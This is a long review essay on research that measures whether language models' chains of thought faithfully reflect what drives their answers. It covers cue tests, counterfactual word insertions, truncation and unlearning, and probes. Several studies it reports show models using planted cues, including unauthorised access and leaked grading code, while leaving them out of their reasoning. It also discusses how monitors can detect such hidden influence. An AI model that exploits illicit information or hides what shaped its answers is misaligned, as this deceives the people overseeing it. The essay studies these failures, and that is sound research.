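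Turpin and colleagues started this line of work in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added cues that favoured a particular answer to questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives two examples of these cues: an answer attributed to an expert, and a pattern in the positions of the right answers among the solved examples. The cues changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought rarely mentioned them.

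According to *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, these results rule out a simple picture in which the question produces the chain and the chain alone produces the answer. They don't show how the cue works, because the test gives the same result in two different cases. The model might settle on the expert's answer at once and then write a chain to suit it, or the cue might influence many small choices along the way, so that the model does reach the answer through the steps it writes. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes the second case and notes that such a chain can sound plausible and be hard to fault on its logic.

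### Scoring the test

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the usual procedure. The model first answers the question without a cue. The researchers then pick one of the other options at random, add a cue that points to it, and have the model answer again. They keep only the cases where the new answer is the cued option, and count how many of the new chains mention the cue:

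acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose explanation mentions the cue / all switched answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions, then answers them again with a cue added, a sentence saying that a professor favours one of the three options the model did not choose. On the second attempt, 760 answers stay the same, 200 change to the professor's option and 40 change to one of the other two. If 45 of the explanations for those 200 answers mention the professor, the acknowledgement rate is 22.5%.

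But a model's answers can vary between attempts, so some of the 200 might have moved without the cue. The 40 answers that moved to options nobody recommended give an idea of how many. There were two such options per question, so chance sent about 20 answers to each, and it probably sent about 20 to the professor's option as well. That leaves 180 switches that the cue caused. If none of the accidental switchers mentioned the professor, the corrected rate is 45 out of 180, or 25%. As a formula:

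share of switches due to the cue = 1 − q / ((n − 2) · p)

Here p is the share of all questions where the answer moved to the cued option (0.20), q is the share where it moved to some other option (0.04), and n is the number of options (4). The result is 0.9, and 22.5% divided by 0.9 is 25%.

The correction is much larger when the questions are so hard that the model is guessing. If 160 answers had moved to the other two options, the cue would account for only 120 of the 200 switches, and the same 45 mentions would give a rate of 37.5%. The formula also assumes that a random change is as likely to land on the cued option as on any other. That is reasonable if the researchers choose the cued option at random, but not if the cue points to the right answer, because a model may find the right answer on a second try without the cue.

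### Cues that reasoning models leave out

In 2025, Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some cues were fairly neutral, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or invented metadata containing the answer. Others were more worrying. In one, the model was told that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, then given the answer and left to decide whether to use it.

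Claude mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and R1 in 39%. For the more worrying cues, a group that included unauthorised access, Claude's rate rose to 41% and R1's fell to 19%.

Chains of thought that left out the cue were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. The models also seemed to mention the cue less often on harder questions. Anthropic notes that real tasks rarely come with hints, and that the models could have answered these multiple-choice questions without writing out any reasoning.

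In March 2026, Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. They ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion weights. The 498 questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a cue and once with each of six cues, which makes 41,832 runs. The cues were:

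- a professor's opinion
- an earlier answer for the model to be consistent with
- a visual pattern that marked an option
- metadata containing the answer
- grading code that revealed which answer would score
- information from unauthorised access

The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the rate Anthropic had found for it.

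The two studies used different prompts, versions of R1 and instructions for deciding what counts as a mention. Young's cues also always pointed to a wrong answer, while some of Anthropic's pointed to the right one, and this difference could matter a lot. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers of 445 logic puzzles, in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If R1 treats multiple-choice questions the same way, adding correct cues would lower its average acknowledgment rate.

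### What counts as a mention

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scores the same 10,276 switched answers with three methods and gets three different results. The count excludes the visual pattern cue, which changed few answers. The first method searches for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second also uses these patterns, then has three language models vote on any case the patterns miss. The third has Claude Sonnet 4 judge in every case whether the cue served as a reason for the answer.

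| Model | Text patterns | Patterns plus three judges | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 93.2% | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 85.5% | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 67.6% | 75.1% | 62.8% |
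| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 37.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 70.9% | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1% | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

A ranking of models by faithfulness depends partly on the judge. Scores range from 39.7% to 89.9% with Sonnet as the judge, and from 37.1% to 98.9% under the second method. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh under Sonnet but first under the second method, and OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third.

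The size of the disagreement depends on the cue.

| Cue | Switched answers | Patterns plus three judges | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grading code | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For the professor's opinion, the second method counted 883 mentions that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet counted 2 that the second method rejected. A chain might mention that a professor favours option B and then give other grounds for choosing B. That is a mention, but a strict reader would say the chain does not present the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer. The better standard depends on the purpose. A bare mention is enough to alert somebody watching for outside influence, but it doesn't make the explanation an accurate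 account of the decision.

Young does not claim that any of the three methods is correct. Automatic judges also make plain mistakes. The one Zaman and Srivastava used matched their own reading 80% of the time.

Another problem is that some answers switch by chance. Young's rate is the share of switched answers where the model mentions the cue, and it does not correct for chance as the worked example does. Each cue appeared in about 6,000 runs, so answers switched in more than half of the runs with the unauthorised-access cue but only about 11% of those with the earlier-answer cue. Chance switches could make up a noticeable part of that 11%, which may partly explain this cue's low acknowledgement rate.

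### Mentions that never reach the answer

Users often see a reasoning model's answer but not its reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the answer separately for keywords in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading cue.

| | Answer mentions the cue | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the cue | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning does not | 0.5% | 11.8% |

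In more than half the cases, a reader who saw only the answer would miss a cue that appeared in the reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B was the most extreme, with cue keywords in 93.0% of its reasoning chains and none of its 819 answers. For Qwen3.5-27B, the cue appeared only in the reasoning in just 19.6% of cases. Models mentioned the professor in both the reasoning and the answer 58.8% of the time. When they used unauthorised information, the keywords appeared only in the reasoning in 62.7% of cases.

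However, the keywords are crude. They include "source", "sequence", "pattern" and "evaluation", which a long chain of thought about a science question could easily contain for other reasons. This would inflate the count for the reasoning more than for the much shorter answer. A short answer also leaves out most of the reasoning, so a missing cue doesn't show that the model was concealing it. The paper's title suggests that the models withhold something they know, which a keyword count can't show.

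How often a model acknowledges a cue also depends on where the cue appears. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. The same preference could appear in the user's message or in the data a tool returned. Twelve of the 15 models acknowledged an implicit cue from the user more often than an explicit one from a tool. Rates measured with cues in the user's message may therefore overstate how often an agent acknowledges cues in the web pages and files it reads.

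Getting models to mention cues more often is not necessarily an improvement. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes an attempt to do this by adjusting models' internal activity while they reason. According to the paper, a model might then mention a cue it did not use, which would make its explanation less faithful. The adjustment might also draw the model's attention to the cue and make the model more likely to follow it. The paper therefore reports how often models use a cue, mention it, and use it without mentioning it. With the adjustment, the last rate still ranged from about 19% to 77%, depending largely on the cue.

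### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava object to the test itself. They argue that any readable explanation leaves something out, so a chain of thought that doesn't mention the professor may be incomplete without being unfaithful. The reasons it does give may still have influenced the answer.

They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, two from the Llama 3 family and one Gemma 3. At least 80% of the switched answers came with chains that did not mention the cue. They then sampled 128 responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k chains would mention it:

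faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that switched to the cued answer, c is the number of those that mention the cue, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of n. With the professor cue and k = 16, Gemma scored nearly 90%, while the two Llama models scored below 50%. With metadata or marks on the cued option, extra attempts barely changed the score. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a score that rises with k suggests the explanations are incomplete, while a flat score suggests they are actually unfaithful.

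I don't think the measure can separate the two.

If each chain has a 13% chance of mentioning the cue, at least one of 16 will mention it about 89% of the time, whatever the reason the others omit it. A user also normally reads only one chain. The scores that stay flat as more chains are sampled are more informative, because they show that some cues almost never appear in the text.

The distinction is still useful because a chain can help produce an answer and still omit the cue that changed it. Zaman and Srivastava also found that many chains that failed the cue test passed tests that alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

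### Inserting a single word

People rarely give a professor's opinion as the reason for an answer. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) used ordinary words instead of such cues. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", it answered "contradiction", which is right because the suit is black. But its explanation was "A man is not a tall person." This fails the test because it doesn't mention "blue", the word that changed the answer.

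Atanasova and colleagues tested four systems based on T5, some of which explained before answering and some after. To find words that changed the answer, they tried random adjectives and adverbs, as well as words suggested by another copy of T5 trained for the purpose. Each method tried up to four words in each of four places. The ranges in the table cover the four systems.

| Task | An insertion changed the answer | Explanation then omitted the word | Omissions as a share of all cases |
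|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| Picking the more nonsensical sentence | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

The last column reports the results of a search for failures, so it does not measure how often explanations are unfaithful in normal use. The researchers point out that a longer search would probably have found more failures. They also concede that an inserted word might change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the text. Whether a system explained before or after answering made no consistent difference.

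A model could pass this test perfectly by copying the whole question into its explanation, since the copy would always include the inserted word. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, fixed this by checking whether explanations mention influential words more often than words that make little difference. They also stopped treating influence as all or nothing. If a word raises the probability of a label from 49% to 51%, the model's answer may change, whereas a rise from 1% to 49% leaves it the same, although the second word had far more effect. They measured the effect as the total variation distance between the probabilities before (P) and after (Q) the insertion:

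TVD = ½ · Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The sum runs over all labels y. With two labels, the distance is 0.02 in the first case and 0.48 in the second. The correlational counterfactual test scores a set of explanations by the correlation between this distance and whether each explanation mentions the word. The score is 0 if mentions are uncorrelated with the distance, so copying the question no longer helps.

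The two tests can disagree sharply. These are the results for the largest Llama 2 model when it answered first:

| Task | Answer-changing words omitted | Correlation between influence and mention |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.41 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.08 |
| Picking the more nonsensical sentence | 70.0% | 0.17 |

The ECQA explanations look the most faithful on the older test. But they are long and repeat much of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not those words affect the answer.

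In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM* (2025), Siegel, Heess and colleagues showed that the correlation also has a weakness: it favours short explanations when few insertions have any effect. For one large Qwen model, only 1.4% of the insertions changed its choice of the more nonsensical sentence, so a long explanation was bound to mention many words that had no effect. The researchers therefore had models explain at five different lengths and compared how often the explanations mentioned words that changed the answer and words that did not. They combined the results into a score that is 0.5 if mentions carry no information about influence and 1 if they separate the two kinds of word perfectly.

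Among the 75 models, larger ones scored higher than smaller ones in the same family. This is encouraging, but Siegel and colleagues caution that on ordinary common-sense questions, an accurate model's real reasons are probably good ones, so stating them doesn't make its explanation look worse. The result may not carry over to cases where people would disapprove of the real reason.

Even large models had strange lapses. Given a description of an older man sweeping the ground while somebody enters a building, the Qwen model assigned almost all the probability to "neutral" for the statement "An older man is outdoors". When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it gave entailment a probability of 93.8%. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, although the man was also sweeping the ground in the original description.

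### Contradictions without a planted cue

All these tests change the question in a way that ordinary users would not. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful chains without adding anything to the questions. They asked models separately whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and did the same with release dates, locations and other comparisons. They kept only pairs in which exactly one answer should be yes.

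One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered no. By the same reasoning, it should have answered yes when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, but it argued that "south" has no practical meaning for places on different continents and answered no again. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second.

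Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Its answers to that type of comparison leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
3. The question it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against this leaning.

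GPT-4o-mini had the most such pairs, at 13.5%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.4%. Reasoning models had far fewer. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with a much larger budget, because it sometimes invented reasons for an answer to a question it had declined to answer with the small one.

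Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out 75% of the cues it used in Anthropic's test but almost never failed this one. The percentages have different denominators. Anthropic counted only cases where something had changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs, and the model answers most pairs consistently. A model that answers both questions in a pair correctly passes, however it reached its answers.

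A contradiction is also less direct evidence of unfaithfulness than a planted cue. As Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge, the order of the names might affect which facts a model recalls. If it recalls one release date for a film in the first question and a different date in the second, each chain could accurately describe an inconsistent process. They reply that models sometimes keep the facts fixed in one version and alter them in the other, and that they could partly read a model's leaning towards yes or no from its internal activity before it began to reason. They describe this evidence as preliminary. The salt flat example is more convincing because Gemini used the same facts both times and changed only the standard.

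### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

In August 2025, Von Arx and Deng of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replied to the cue studies in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. They propose treating a chain of thought as a tool rather than as the model's account of itself. A model can take in "the answer is A" without writing anything, so there is no particular reason for the cue to appear in its chain. But if the cue takes several steps to work out, the model has to do that work somewhere, and the chain is the obvious place.

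To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, a fake software log gives the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. For each clue, METR estimated how much probability each model gave to the right solution when it could not reason in writing. By this measure, the three cues METR had copied from Anthropic's work were trivial for every model.

METR also replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, and kept only problems that the model had failed all ten times it tried them. A model is very unlikely to guess a number such as 4,056, so there is no need to correct for chance. METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B.

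Among 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three where the chain plausibly hid what the model was doing. This count depends on a more lenient standard than Anthropic's, under which a chain passed if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out. In METR's illustration, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. The chain gives a false source for the sum but passes because it shows the arithmetic. When METR required the chain to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

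METR then tested whether an observer could tell from the chain that the model had used a clue. The observer, OpenAI's o3, saw the problem, the chain and the answer, but not the clue. It identified 99.3% of the runs in which the model had used a clue and correctly judged that the model had not used one in 96.2% of the others. Even for trivial clues, which the chains often did not mention, it identified 99% of such runs on average.

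These figures probably overstate how well the detector would work in practice. The runs with clues were on problems that the model could not solve, and the runs without clues were on problems it had solved at least once. A correct answer with no working derivation would therefore reveal that the model had used a clue, but many real influences leave no such gap in the reasoning. False alarms would also be a problem where misbehaviour is rare. If one run in 1,000 used a clue, the detector would flag about 38 runs that hadn't used one for every run that had.

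The models also used the clues unusually often because METR prompted them to. Without that prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time. METR calls the prompt rather unnatural, and it might also have encouraged the models to mention the clues. METR tried other prompts designed to make the models hide their reasoning, and reports that the results held up under modest pressure of this kind.

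METR's reply undermines the argument that a low acknowledgement rate makes reading chains useless. Claude's 25% is the share of chains that mention a simple cue, and an observer may detect the cue's influence in far more chains from a missing derivation or an abrupt change of answer. But a factor that a chain does not mention may still have affected the answer. This matters most for influences that need no working out. A preference for male applicants could decide a close hiring case without any written reasoning, so a chain that discusses only qualifications is weak evidence that the model ignored gender. Sabotaging a piece of software over many steps would be much harder without writing some of the planning in the chain.

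## Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

In the cue tests, researchers change the question and let the model write a new chain of thought. To test whether a model uses the reasoning it has already written, they keep the question the same, alter the reasoning and ask for the answer again.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known set of these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their main model was a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters. They gave it questions from eight multiple-choice datasets and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences each.

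### Four ways to alter a chain

| Change to the chain | If the result stays the same | If the result changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | The model can give this answer without the missing sentences | The missing sentences affected the answer |
| Insert a mistake | The model ignored the mistake or corrected it | The model followed the altered text |
| Paraphrase it | The exact wording did not matter | The wording may have carried information that readers can't see |
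| Replace it with filler | Extra tokens alone are no better than no chain | The model can use extra tokens for computation that the text does not show |

Lanham and colleagues had another model rewrite one sentence of the chain of thought to include a mistake, then let the original model write the rest. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. In the original chain, the model multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%. When the altered sentence changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the answer options, and chose 4.67%.

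In the truncation test, the researchers cut each chain after every sentence in turn and recorded how often the answer matched the one from the full chain. The score is 0 if the answer always matches, however early the cut, and approaches 1 if it rarely matches until the end. They scored the mistake test the same way.

| Task | Truncation score | Mistake score | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
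|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
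| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three sets of science questions. On LogiQA the chain often changed the answer, but accuracy rose by only one point, so the chain must have made nearly as many answers wrong as it corrected.

The mistake scores are higher than the truncation scores on every task. When a correct sentence is missing, the model can work out the rest for itself, but a false sentence gives it something wrong to follow. A changed answer therefore shows that the model read the chain, though it might have done just as well without one. An unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignored the chain, because the model writes the rest of the chain after the mistake and may correct the error there.

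Truncation avoids some of these problems because everything left in the chain is text the model really wrote. It can also detect an effect too small to change the answer. *LIFT* (2025) measures the influence of step i and everything after it as

sᵢ = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

where q is the question, r is the whole chain and a is the answer. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 after the full chain and 0.3 after the first two steps, the score for step 3 is log 3, or about 1.1. A score near zero means the earlier steps had already settled the answer.

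Paraphrasing made little difference to accuracy on almost all the tasks. The model that reworded the chains had not seen the question, so it could not add the answer itself. Lanham and colleagues tested whether filler would help by replacing the chains with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest chain. Accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly, though that result may not hold for other models. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2024 papers for the view that a chain also gives a model extra computation, regardless of its wording.

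### Larger models and easier questions

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by checking how often each gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought. On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from a chain of thought, probably because they could not reason well in writing.

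The researchers then had the models add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits each, a task whose difficulty they could control. Larger models depended less on the chain for every kind of problem, and all the models depended on it less when the problems were easier.

Lanham and colleagues describe this as larger models producing less faithful reasoning, and suggest choosing a less capable model when faithful explanations matter. But the comparison measures how much a model needs its chain. A model that can add four numbers without writing anything down will give the same answer with or without the chain, even if the sums it writes accurately describe what it did. They acknowledge that nobody can know whether a chain matches the model's real reasoning without some independent way of observing that reasoning.

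### Necessary steps and sufficient steps

Other researchers test the steps of a chain one at a time. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, call a step necessary if removing it changes the answer, and sufficient if the model gives the same answer when it sees only the question and that step. They combine the two into one score:

score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

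Necessity is the share of steps that are necessary, and sufficiency is the share that are sufficient. The score is necessity multiplied by one minus sufficiency, so a six-step chain with two necessary steps and one sufficient step scores 0.33 × 0.83, or 0.28. A score of 0 is supposed to mean that the reasoning is decorative.

A short example shows why it might not be. A shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens and sells 30 pens. How many are left? Suppose a model can do one sum at a time without writing, but not two, and writes this chain:

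1. 12 boxes of 8 pens make 96 pens.
2. The shop sells 30 of them.
3. 96 − 30 = 66.
4. So 66 pens are left.

If you remove step 1, the model can still read the answer from step 3, and if you remove step 3, it can read it from step 4. No step is necessary, so necessity is 0. Steps 1, 3 and 4 are each sufficient, because step 1 leaves only one sum to do and the other two contain the answer, so sufficiency is 0.75. The overall score is 0, even though the model could not have solved the problem without the chain.

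Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 models on up to six tasks. These are some of their results for judging whether a review is positive or negative and for the school mathematics problems in GSM8K:

| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Mathematics: necessity | Mathematics: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
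| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion weights) | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

The low necessity of written reasoning for GPT-5.4 and Claude on reviews is not very surprising. The review stays in the prompt throughout, and a strong model can tell whether a short review is positive without any written reasoning.

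Necessity was higher when the question was less clear-cut. The researchers wrote reviews with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. On these, necessity was 35% for Claude and 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 3% and 8% on reviews with a single signal. When the evidence is mixed, removing the sentence about one side can change the answer.

The figures for o4-mini are harder to believe. Given the whole review and one step of its own reasoning, it repeated its original answer only 1.6% of the time, while guessing between two options would have matched about half the time. The program that read the answers may often have failed to find one in o4-mini's replies, and if it counted these cases as changed answers, that would have made the steps look necessary. Basu and Chakraborty had already corrected a similar fault in how the program read answers on a task about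 news topics, which lowered Claude's necessity from 73% to 3.5%. Also, o4-mini is a reasoning model, and users can't see its full reasoning. Young found that reasoning and visible answers often differ in what they mention, so removing sentences from the visible text may reveal little about the hidden part.

Similar doubts apply to what the researchers call scaffolding, where a chain greatly improves accuracy but no single step matters. The main example is Kimi-K2.5, which solved 96% of the mathematics problems with a chain and 2% without. But without a chain it also judged only 3% of reviews correctly, when guessing would get about half right. The researchers tried three prompt formats to rule out a formatting problem, and concluded that the model can't answer without reasoning. Formatting may still be the better explanation. Even if the accuracy gain is real, low necessity doesn't show that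 the content of the steps is unimportant, as the pen example shows.

Basu and Chakraborty consider the possibility that a chain contains several routes to the answer. They argue that if there are k separate routes, removing one step can break at most one of them, so necessity is at most 1/k. They conclude that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd for judging a review. This gets the inequality backwards. If necessity is at most 1/k, then 0.1% means there are *at most* 1,000 routes, and two are enough to make every step unnecessary.

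### Erasing a step from the weights

Tutek and colleagues object that deleting a sentence from the chain, such as one saying that steel conducts electricity, leaves that information in the model's weights. They therefore distinguish contextual faithfulness (whether the answer depends on the written text) from parametric faithfulness (whether the text matches what the model draws from its weights).

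To test the second, they make the model unlearn one step at a time:

1. The model writes a chain and answers the question.
2. The researchers adjust some of its weights so that the content words of one sentence become less likely, while keeping its other output as similar as possible.
3. They ask the altered model for the answer directly, without a chain.
4. They restore the original model and repeat this for the next sentence.

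One test counts a chain as faithful if making the model unlearn any step changes its answer. Zaman and Srivastava point out that this test only works for questions the model answers the same way with and without a chain.

The researchers tested four models with 3 to 8 billion weights on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Unlearning changed the answer for 22% to 71% of chains, depending on the model and task. Inserting a mistake into the text changed the answer for 16% to 65%. The unlearning figure was higher in 12 of the 16 combinations, which suggests that altering the text can underestimate how closely a chain matches the model's knowledge. The comparison somewhat favours unlearning, though, because the researchers erased every step in turn but, by their description, altered only one step in the mistake test.

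The unlearning study treats its figures as a lower bound because its test doesn't show why an answer survives. The unlearning may have failed, the model may have had another good reason for the answer, or the chain may have been unfaithful.

The main worry in the other direction is that the procedure may damage more than the targeted fact. The altered models still gave the same answers to about 95–99% of 20 other questions from the same dataset, and their general knowledge scores hardly changed. These results rule out widespread damage, but they are weaker evidence against damage to other knowledge about the same subject, which could change the answer even if the model had never used the erased step.

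### Where in the chain the influence fades

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked which part of a chain matters most. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and measured the model's margin, which is how far the score of the correct answer exceeds that of the best alternative. The influence of a step is

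influence = 100 × (margin with original chain − margin with corrupted chain) / |margin with original chain|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the influence is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, the influence is −50, meaning the model was more confident in the correct answer after the corruption.

They report that influence peaks about 70% to 85% of the way through a chain, a point they call the reasoning horizon, and that later steps contribute little or do harm. The table shows where each peak fell for the three models, which had 6.7 to 9 billion weights. The tasks were GSM8K, logic puzzles about invented categories, and working out which bracket closes a sequence.

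| Task | Steps | Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek-Coder | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8 | step 6 (75%) | step 5 (63%) | step 6 (75%) |
| Brackets | 12 | step 11 (92%) | step 11 (92%) | step 9 (75%) |
| Logic | 16 | step 16 (100%) | step 16 (100%) | step 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine peaks are within the reported range, and two are at the last step, after which no fading could be observed. The average is 82%, but with 100 examples per task and such small models, this is far from enough to establish a general law about chains of thought.

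It is also unclear why the influence fades. Because the researchers deleted everything after the corrupted step, low influence late in the chain may mean that the model ignores late steps or that it had already got the answer from earlier ones, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a last step that only restates the result would have little influence even if the model had relied on every earlier step.

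Influence varied more between models than between positions in the chain. On the mathematics problems, average influence was about 96 for both Llama and DeepSeek-Coder. On the logic puzzles, it was 84 for DeepSeek-Coder, 21 for Llama and −52 for Gemma, although Gemma got 99% of the puzzles right. Gemma evidently didn't need its chain to solve them, and a complete, correct chain made it less confident than a shortened one containing an error.

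### Reading the answer before the reasoning ends

In all the tests so far, researchers infer what a model is doing from its answers. They can also look at its activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from these numbers, such as whether a sentence is in French. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain that information.

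A model may not use the information that a probe can decode from its activations. In Ye and colleagues' bracket task, a probe on Gemma's activations correctly identified the number of open brackets 82% of the time, but Gemma answered none of the questions correctly when it wrote a full chain of thought.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, from unfinished chains of thought. They compared the probes with two other methods. In one, they interrupted the model and made it answer immediately. In the other, they used Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify which answer, if any, the model had reached in the unfinished chain.

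On a cleaned-up version of MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning of the chain, long before Gemini could identify an answer in the text. On the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and Gemini's rose over the chain. For R1, the average difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between the easier MMLU questions and the harder GPQA Diamond ones was smaller.

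The researchers call the reasoning on easy questions "performative". One example is a question about what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability of over 90% before R1 had written anything, but R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

However, a model that would give an answer if interrupted may still change that answer with further reasoning. In another example, about the output of a line of Python code, the probe's confidence in one option rose to 90%. After R1's reasoning took into account that the question specified Python 3, both the text and the probe switched to a different option. On easy questions, this kind of checking will usually confirm the first answer and look redundant afterwards.

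Reasoning after the probe became confident usually added little accuracy. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1's reasoning once the probe was 95% confident and took the probe's answer, they kept 97% of R1's accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half of the tokens. So even on hard questions, much of the chain comes after the answer is available, though by then a reader can usually find the answer in the text too.

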